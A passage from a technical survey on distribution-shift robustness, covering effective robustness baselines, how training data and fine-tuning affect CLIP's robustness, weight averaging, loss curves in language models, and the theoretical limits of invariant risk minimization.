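Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, and Miller's group used the probit scale. In this example the two scales give results that differ by 0.8 points, which is most of the gain reported for EfficientNet-L2. A baseline that includes models at least as accurate as the new one largely avoids this discrepancy.

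Some researchers replace the difference with a ratio, OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, which needs no fitted line. But the ratio changes along the line even though $\rho$ stays at zero. For standard models with the slope of 0.7, it rises from 0.91 at 90% ID accuracy to 0.96 at 99%. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of passing attention patterns from one vision transformer to another, the correlation between a checkpoint's maturity and its robustness was 0.98 with the ratio but −0.56 with the difference from a probit line. Later checkpoints had gained OOD accuracy, but less than their ID gains predicted. The paper treats the negative correlation only as a sensitivity check, because its baseline had 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, too few and too similar to determine the line well.

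### Models with different training data

The definition also assumes that one test set measures ID accuracy for every model. This was reasonable when nearly all the compared models were trained on ImageNet, but it fails for models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned web images.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse which group of models appears more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, by testing both on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models when ImageNet accuracy was the predictor of ImageNetV2 accuracy, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for YFCC models when the predictor was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

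A model usually does worse on a test set that doesn't match its training data. Using that test set to measure its ID accuracy makes the predicted OOD accuracy too low, so the model appears robust.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, one for each training distribution. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the baseline is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

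where $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and regression determines the weights $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$. The baseline is now a plane, and effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the value the plane predicts. To fit it, the team used models trained on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two. The table shows averages over four test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. LAION is another collection of captioned web images.

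| Comparison | Models trained on | $\rho$ from ImageNet accuracy alone | $\rho$ from both ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |

A second predictor can only improve the fit to the models used for fitting, so averages near zero are partly to be expected. The size of the improvement is more persuasive. In the LAION comparison, $R^2$ rose from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 on sketches.

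Models left out of the fit provide a stricter test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average $\rho$ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but that average combines 7.5 points on ImageNet-R with negative values on sketches and ObjectNet. When a LAION-trained model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet were averaged, a $\rho$ of 4.7 points remained. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from this result because it is unclear what such a model's training distribution is.

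The corrected measure attributes the LAION models' advantage on sketches to their training data, whereas the original measure could suggest that the training method produced it. The models' accuracy on sketches is the same under both measures, so the distinction matters to a researcher deciding whether to work on methods or data, but not to an engineer choosing a model for sketches.

The remedy requires training distributions that are known and fairly similar, and a labelled test set for each. Shi and colleagues made the test sets for YFCC and LAION by automatically matching captions to class names. They also acknowledge that web-scale training data may contain images resembling the OOD test sets. Outsiders can't apply the measure to a model with undisclosed training data because they can't construct the matching ID test set.

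## Training data as the main source of effective robustness

Of the interventions that Taori and colleagues tested in 2020, only training on more data raised models above the line on several natural shifts, though not reliably. The Gaussian model of the line assumes that a classifier's weights are independent of the shift. Pretraining on a large general dataset before training on the task itself can break this assumption, which may explain why more data can work where other interventions fail.

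A slight dependence between a classifier's weights and the shift would be enough to produce effective robustness. In the simulation described earlier, a classifier's deviation from the line on the probit scale is about 16 times the cosine of the angle between its weights and the shift. This cosine is typically about 0.003 by chance. If pretraining raised it to 0.02, the weights and the shift would still be almost at right angles, but a model with 90% ID accuracy would have an OOD accuracy of 88.7% instead of 81.5%.

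Miller and colleagues found mixed evidence of such an effect in real networks. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on data for a new task. ID accuracy here refers to the new task's data, not to ImageNet. The pretrained networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, both ID and OOD. On CIFAR-10 and the FMoW satellite images, however, they stayed on the same line as the others, so pretraining added no effective robustness. On the iWildCam camera-trap images, they followed a different line.

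Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the difference is related to viewpoint. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may help a network handle a new camera position, but satellite images are always taken from above.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, brought much larger gains. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar lists for an image and its own caption and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task's labelled examples.

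Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of this difference: the number of training images, their distribution, the training captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture and model size didn't matter, and the earlier experiments with random subsets of training data had made quantity alone an unlikely cause.

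To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some networks on these images and texts with CLIP's method, and others on the same images with class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

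Another experiment removed almost all the language from a dataset that does produce robustness, 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC. The team first trained a network on the images alone, using a method that learns to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, with that name as the label. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

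The remaining candidates did no better. Some of the more than one hundred prompt variations seemed to increase effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Training on ImageNet images with contrastive methods produced little or no effective robustness.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) supports the same conclusion. A network pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, classified ImageNet pictures zero-shot by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same, even though it was trained without captions.

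These results are strong evidence that the training distribution matters most. They also fit Shi and colleagues' earlier finding that most of the apparent advantage of web-trained models disappears once the baseline accounts for both training distributions. But the controlled experiments used models with low accuracy. They also show only which datasets produce robustness, not which property of the data is responsible. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to diversity, but they did not vary diversity independently.

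### Mixing sources dilutes the best one

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (images and alt-text from web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and Wikipedia. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. On other shifts the sources differed, and none was best on all of them. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

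Models trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between the lines for models trained on either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Models trained on all 30 million available images fell on the same line as those trained on the half-sized mixture, so the additional data didn't restore the robustness of the better source.

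When the outputs of two models, each trained on a different source, are averaged, the combination falls on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as a model trained on an equal mixture of the sources. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of adding a new source without retraining on all the data. Nguyen and colleagues also prove, for a simple data model, that mixing sources dilutes the robustness gained from the better one.

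These results concern only effective robustness, and a larger mixture may still raise accuracy by moving a model along its line. The results show that a dataset's benefit depends on the shift. This is easier to explain if each source supplies information about particular kinds of image than if web data confers a general ability to handle change.

### How fine-tuning removes the gain

Zero-shot models are often less accurate on a specific task than models trained for it, so developers usually fine-tune them. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained networks, effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2 and on a replication of CIFAR-10, although some remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, the test set of artistic renditions. Networks trained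 from scratch never had significant effective robustness. OOD accuracy kept rising while effective robustness fell, but by less than the gains in ID accuracy predicted.

At their peak, the pretrained networks also made unusual predictions. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. One pretrained network got 10% of those images (237) right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. This breaks the near-ordering of models that Mania and Sra used to explain the line. After fine-tuning, the pretrained network's mistakes resembled those of standard models. CLIP's mistakes remained somewhat unusual even after its effective robustness had fallen almost to zero, so making different mistakes is not enough to put a model above the line.

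Reducing forgetting did not help a network retain effective robustness during fine-tuning, although forgetting is an obvious possible cause of the loss. A network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data kept its accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the original output classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples also failed to preserve effective robustness.

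In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation based on how gradient descent changes a network's features. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only the last layer. Across ten shifts, full fine-tuning had the higher average ID accuracy, 85% against 83%, but the lower OOD accuracy, 59% against 66%.

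In their model, a matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and a last layer $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. For a training example with target $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$2\,(f(x) - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

Every update is therefore a multiple of some training input. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, $x^\top u = 0$ for each input $x$, so fine-tuning never changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning adapts the features for the kinds of variation present in the training data and leaves the others unchanged, but the same last layer has to work with both.

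A small example shows how full fine-tuning can damage a pretrained feature. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero. Linear probing learns to multiply the feature by 2, which is correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning, with the last layer starting at zero, changes both the multiplier and the feature. With very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature $1.6x_1 + x_2$. The prediction is then $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

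If fine-tuning starts from the multiplier 2 that linear probing found, it has no error to correct and the feature stays intact. Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In their experiments, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point ID and 10 points OOD on average, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than linear probing alone when the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor, as the theory predicts.

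### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simpler remedy, which they call WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned model, the new model has the weights

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ this is a plain average, and it requires no extra compute in training or use. The table gives accuracies in percent for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

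| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

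Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet and 6 on ImageNetV2, its close replica, but lowered it on the four shifts that look less like ImageNet. Training only the last layer did less harm, in line with Kumar and colleagues' results. The averaged model was better than the fully fine-tuned one on every test set, including ImageNet.

The success of weight averaging is surprising because networks are not linear in their weights, and averaging two that started from different random values usually gives a model no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that, in this case, the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the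 zero-shot model was more confident under shift, so the average tended to follow the stronger model in each setting. They do not fully explain why averaging works when the whole network is fine-tuned.

WiSE-FT also makes model selection easier. Before averaging, two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, so a developer with only ImageNet data could not have told which was better. Averaging made the choice of learning rate matter much less. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ was close to optimal in most tests, although finding the best value for a particular shift still requires labelled data from it.

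Weight averaging is only a partial remedy because the averaged model still loses about 10 points between ImageNet and the shifted test sets, and because it depends on robustness from pretraining. The technique has since spread to language models for a different purpose. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that averaging early and late fine-tuning checkpoints combined the varied answers of the early ones with the higher single-try accuracy of the late ones.

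### Generalization or coverage?

The benchmarks used to test CLIP count as out-of-distribution because they differ from ImageNet, but CLIP did not learn from ImageNet. A model trained on web data may do well on sketches and paintings because it has already seen many of them in training.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first tested the narrowest version of this objection, that the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They found that LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model was also more accurate on the duplicated sketches, classifying 69% of them correctly but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

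To test whether these images explained CLIP's performance, the team found each test image's nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set, deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that neighbour was, and retrained CLIP. The test images were now no closer to LAION than to ImageNet, but accuracy on the corresponding benchmarks fell only marginally, so near-copies account for little of CLIP's advantage.

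Removing close matches to particular sketches still leaves millions of other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier experiment's filtered data were renditions (drawings, paintings and similar depictions). They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted as photographs really were photographs. This gave them 57 million web images, almost all of them photographs. They cleaned the test sets in the same way.

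A CLIP model trained on the photographs alone reached 39.7% accuracy on photographic test sets and 17.8% on renditions. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions changed these accuracies to 39.0% and 40.8%. A model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size reached 37.0% and 39.6%. So more than half of the accuracy on renditions came from having renditions in the training data. The comparison is convincing because the number of images and the training method were held fixed, and the relative loss of accuracy was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

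Between 8% and 14% of the deduplicated LAION images are renditions, so in WILDS terms the sketch test is closer to subpopulation shift than to domain generalization. A higher score on sketches shows that the model performs well on a type of image that makes up a minority of its training data. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a style absent from that data.

Two other results limit the objection. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some knowledge carries over between styles. The model trained only on photographs also kept CLIP's full effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs. Coverage may explain that robustness too, since web photographs show objects from many angles and in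 many settings, but the experiment didn't test this because it removed only renditions, not unusual viewpoints or backgrounds.

The distinction between generalization and coverage matters for a hospital with a new type of scanner, whose images can't have been on the web when the model was trained. Coverage also makes it harder to compare training methods that start from a pretrained model, because the pretraining data may already include the supposedly unseen domain.

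### Tests on less familiar images

Developers can't easily retrain a web-scale model with a chosen domain removed from its training data, so researchers have looked for easier ways to test it on unfamiliar data. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset by how much its images and class names differed from ImageNet's. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on datasets with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.76.

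Most of that relation came from the class names. The correlation was −0.61 with the text score alone and −0.10 with the image score alone. The scores measure distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining data. The result therefore suggests that fine-tuning on ImageNet helps less on tasks far from ImageNet. It is weaker evidence that CLIP fails on images unlike any it has seen.

The team's other test addressed the coverage question more directly. They trained CLIP to "unlearn" DomainNet, a benchmark of photographs, clip art, paintings and drawings, by making its features for these images indistinguishable from its features for random noise. They also trained it on ordinary captioned images at the same time to help preserve its other abilities. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its quick drawings. Existing robust fine-tuning methods, which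 are designed to keep a model close to its pretrained version, did significantly worse when applied to this altered CLIP.

This agrees with the experiment on web photographs but is weaker evidence. Unlearning also lowered accuracy by about 7 points on DomainNet's real photographs and 5 on ImageNet, so part of the later decline may reflect general damage to the model.

### Data and the line in language models

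In language models, too, the pretraining data largely determine the curve that relates a model's losses on two datasets. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, used such curves to predict how a large model trained on one corpus would have done with another. A developer can train a few small models on the new corpus, fit the curve that relates losses under the two corpora, and use it to translate the existing results. With eight small runs on the new corpus, this could predict better than a scaling law fitted to those runs alone.

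In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama models with Mamba models in pairs. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, or word fragments.

| Pretraining data | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same corpus | Average loss on five question sets | Loss on MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
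| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The two architectures, when trained on the same corpus, reached the same loss on that corpus to two decimal places, and their average losses on the questions differed by at most 0.16. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with either of the other corpora raised the average loss on the questions by between 0.64 and 0.87. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on their own corpus but did much worse on the questions than the FineWeb-Edu models. Losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, since some text is easier to predict, but this result does mean that one can infer little about performance on other tasks from a low training loss without also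 knowing the training data.

Models trained on C4 performed about as well on average as models trained on the Pile, but they had lower losses on everyday physical reasoning and on choosing plausible continuations, and higher losses on science and exam questions. Nguyen and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off between image sources.

Coverage is a plausible explanation here too. The web pages in FineWeb-Edu were selected for their educational value, so they probably resemble exam questions more than typical web text does. The team did not test this explanation by removing such pages. Even removing duplicates from the Pile moved models to a slightly different curve, which suggests that fairly small changes to a corpus can matter.

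The curves describe losses, not accuracies. One Mamba model's loss on a set of hard science questions followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Architecture may also matter more outside the range the team tested. Some downloaded models departed from the curves, possibly because they used the same weights to encode words and to predict them. The team also cites a method of gradually deepening a network during training that changes how loss translates into accuracy. The experiments cover only pretraining, so they don't show whether later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning moves a language model off its curve, as fine-tuning does with CLIP.

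## Invariant risk minimization and its theoretical limits

Pretraining data can't cover every shift, so researchers have also tried to change what a network learns from the data it has. The best-known attempt is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses the differences between training domains to find features that should remain predictive in new domains.

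### The argument for invariance

In the cow example, the link between label and background varies between countries, but the animal's shape is the reason people label a picture "cow", and it stays the same everywhere. A method that keeps only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain should discard the grass and keep the shape. The relation between shape and label should also hold in unsampled domains, because it reflects how the labels came about.

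Statisticians had already developed this idea for tables of measured variables. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, searches for a subset of variables with a stable relation to the outcome. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and single pixels are not meaningful causes. IRM learns features instead of selecting among measured variables.

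Let $\Phi$ be the part of a network that turns an input into features, and $w$ the classifier that turns features into a prediction. The pair is an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is optimal in every domain. For the usual losses, this means that for any two domains $e$ and $e'$ and any feature value $h$ that occurs in both,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

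In other words, a given feature value goes with the same average label everywhere.

The aim is to minimize the risk in the worst domain, $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $e$ ranges over all possible domains, not only those in the training data. These domains can differ in any way that leaves the average relation between the label and its direct causes intact and keeps the label's noise within a finite range. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over these domains uses only the direct causes.

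### A three-variable example

Suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ given two training domains, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear coefficients depend on which variables the regression uses.

| Variables used | Coefficients | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
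|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both domains. ERM on the pooled data gives roughly $0.06X_1 + 0.94X_2$. It relies on $X_2$ because $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1, whereas $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10 or 20, depending on the domain. The pooled fit has a mean squared error of 0.94 on the training data, compared with 15 for $X_1$ alone.

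Suppose that $X_2$ is fixed at zero in a new domain where $\sigma^2$ is 15. The pooled rule's error rises to 28, while the error of the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ remains 15. If $X_2$ is instead fixed at 1,000, the pooled rule's error is about 879,000. Since $X_2$ could take any value, only the rule that ignores it has a finite worst-case error.

Some simpler remedies also fail here. Minimizing the error in the worst training domain amounts to reweighting the domains, and every weighting still favours $X_2$. Methods that look for features with the same distribution in each domain would reject $X_1$ because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every domain, but the noise in $Y$ changes between domains.

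### From the principle to a trainable penalty

IRM combines low training error with the requirement of a shared optimal classifier:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

Each constraint contains its own optimization problem, so every change to the features would require finding the best classifier for each domain again. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version in several steps.

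"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraints with a penalty. The distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain is a poor penalty because it can be discontinuous at the solution. If the features in the three-variable example include $X_2$ with a tiny weight, the best classifier compensates with a huge coefficient, so the penalty jumps when that weight reaches zero, which is where the solution lies. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ instead varies smoothly and, for convex losses, is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

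Another problem is that a network can shrink its features and enlarge $w$ to match, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix $w$ and train only $\Phi$. They prove that for linear predictors nothing is lost by taking $w$ to be the single number 1. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\rVert^2$$

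Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, $w$ multiplies its output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the risk is half the mean squared error, the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\Phi]$. It is zero when rescaling all the outputs would not reduce the error in that domain.

For the pooled rule in the example, the gradient is $+0.29$ in the domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $-0.29$ in the other. Its outputs are slightly too large for one domain and slightly too small for the other. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a gradient of zero in both. To find all the linear rules that pass, write a rule as $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ and let $a = v_1 + v_2$ and $b = v_2$. The gradient vanishes when

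$$\sigma^2(a^2 + b^2 - a - b) + b^2 = 0$$

This can hold for two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b = 0$, which leaves $a = 1$ or $a = 0$. The passing rules are $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and the useless rule that always predicts zero. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) makes a similar point about random predictions, which are invariant but not accurate. The first term of the objective is meant to exclude such solutions.

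However, the penalty on the pooled rule is only 0.09 per domain. Because the pooled rule fits the training data much better, the objective is lower for $\hat{Y} = X_1$ only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 82.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear data and sufficiently many and varied training domains, a predictor that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains. They left a similar result for nonlinear networks as an open problem.

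### Colored MNIST

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests IRMv1 on a neural network using a dataset built from MNIST digits, in which colour is a spurious feature. The label is 0 for digits below 5 and 1 for the others, except that a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each digit is then coloured red or green, with one colour for each label. The colour disagrees with the final label 20% of the time in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

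A network that used only the digit's shape would be right 75% of the time in every domain, while one that used only colour would be right 85% of the time on average in the training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

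ERM relied mainly on colour, and its test accuracy was much worse than chance. IRMv1's training accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of a network trained without colour.

The choice of hyperparameters made this comparison less fair than it looks. As Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the IRMv1 network was chosen for the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test domains, whereas the ERM settings were arbitrary. They reran both methods 100 times with random hyperparameters and squared loss, and IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the network by its objective on the training domains, as a real user would have to, its test loss was higher than that of always predicting zero.

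### More spurious features than domains

IRM can exclude a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that a combination of spurious features can have the same relation to the label in every training domain, even when each feature's own relation differs, so IRM can fail to exclude the combination.

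In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$. The invariant features $z_c$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every domain. The $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ have a mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the domain. The network's input is a function of $z_c$ and $z_e$ from which one could in principle recover both.

If two spurious features have variance 1 and their means are $(2, 1)$ in one training domain and $(1, 2)$ in the other, IRM would reject each feature alone, because its best coefficient is 4 in one domain and 2 in the other. But their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ has a mean of 2.12 and a variance of 1 in both domains, so the same classifier is optimal for it in both, and IRM accepts it as invariant.

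This combination is right 98% of the time in training. If the only truly invariant feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, it is right 84% of the time, so the combination scores better under IRM's objective. In a new domain with means $(-2, -1)$, the combination is right less than 2% of the time. A third training domain with means $(1, 1)$ would have shown that the combination is not invariant, because its mean there is 1.41.

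Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general result for linear data with unlimited examples, $E$ training domains and $d_e$ spurious features. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases IRM recovers the best predictor that uses only invariant features. If $E \leq d_e$ and the domain means of the spurious features are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a strictly lower risk than the best invariant predictor. Photographs probably have far more spurious features than the few domains in a typical dataset.

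### Invariance near the training data only

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a wrong predictor that none of the training domains rules out. Researchers had hoped that each additional domain would likewise remove some of the wrong solutions.

1. Draw a ball around the centre of each class in each training domain, in the space of spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's examples.
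2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Everywhere else, use all the features, exactly as ERM would.

With 100 spurious features of variance 1, an example's typical distance from its centre is 10, and balls with a radius of about 14 contain all but four in a million training examples. On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal invariant one, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. It has lower risk than the ideal predictor on the few examples outside the balls, so it may even achieve a lower value of the objective.

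If a new domain's centres are at least 44 units from those of the five training domains, the theorem guarantees that the predictor agrees with ERM on at least 99.98% of the new examples. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM gives no protection when new data are far from the training data, which is the situation it was meant for. If the training domains cover the space of possible domains, ERM should perform well too.

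This result shows that IRM's penalty doesn't exclude such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a network that switches rules at the edge of a ball. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction requires domains that barely overlap, which in effect lets the network memorize them. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat ERM only when the domains overlap substantially.

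### When the practical penalty misses the invariance

The original IRM constraint allows any classifier $w$, but IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output would help. Kamath and colleagues found that this simplification alone can cause failure, even with unlimited data and domains.

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The shape bit $X_1$, the colour bit $X_2$ and the label are each 1 or $-1$. The shape bit differs from the label with the same probability in every domain, while the colour bit differs from it with a probability $\beta$ that varies between domains. With the original 25% label noise, IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ finds the right predictor. They then lowered the noise to 10% and set $\beta$ to 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training domains.

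Let $a$ be the output when both bits are 1 and $b$ the output when the shape is 1 and the colour is $-1$, with opposite signs for the opposite inputs. The IRMv1 gradient vanishes in both training domains only if

$$(a - b)\big(1 - 0.8(a + b)\big) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9a^2 + 0.1b^2 = 0.9a - 0.1b$$

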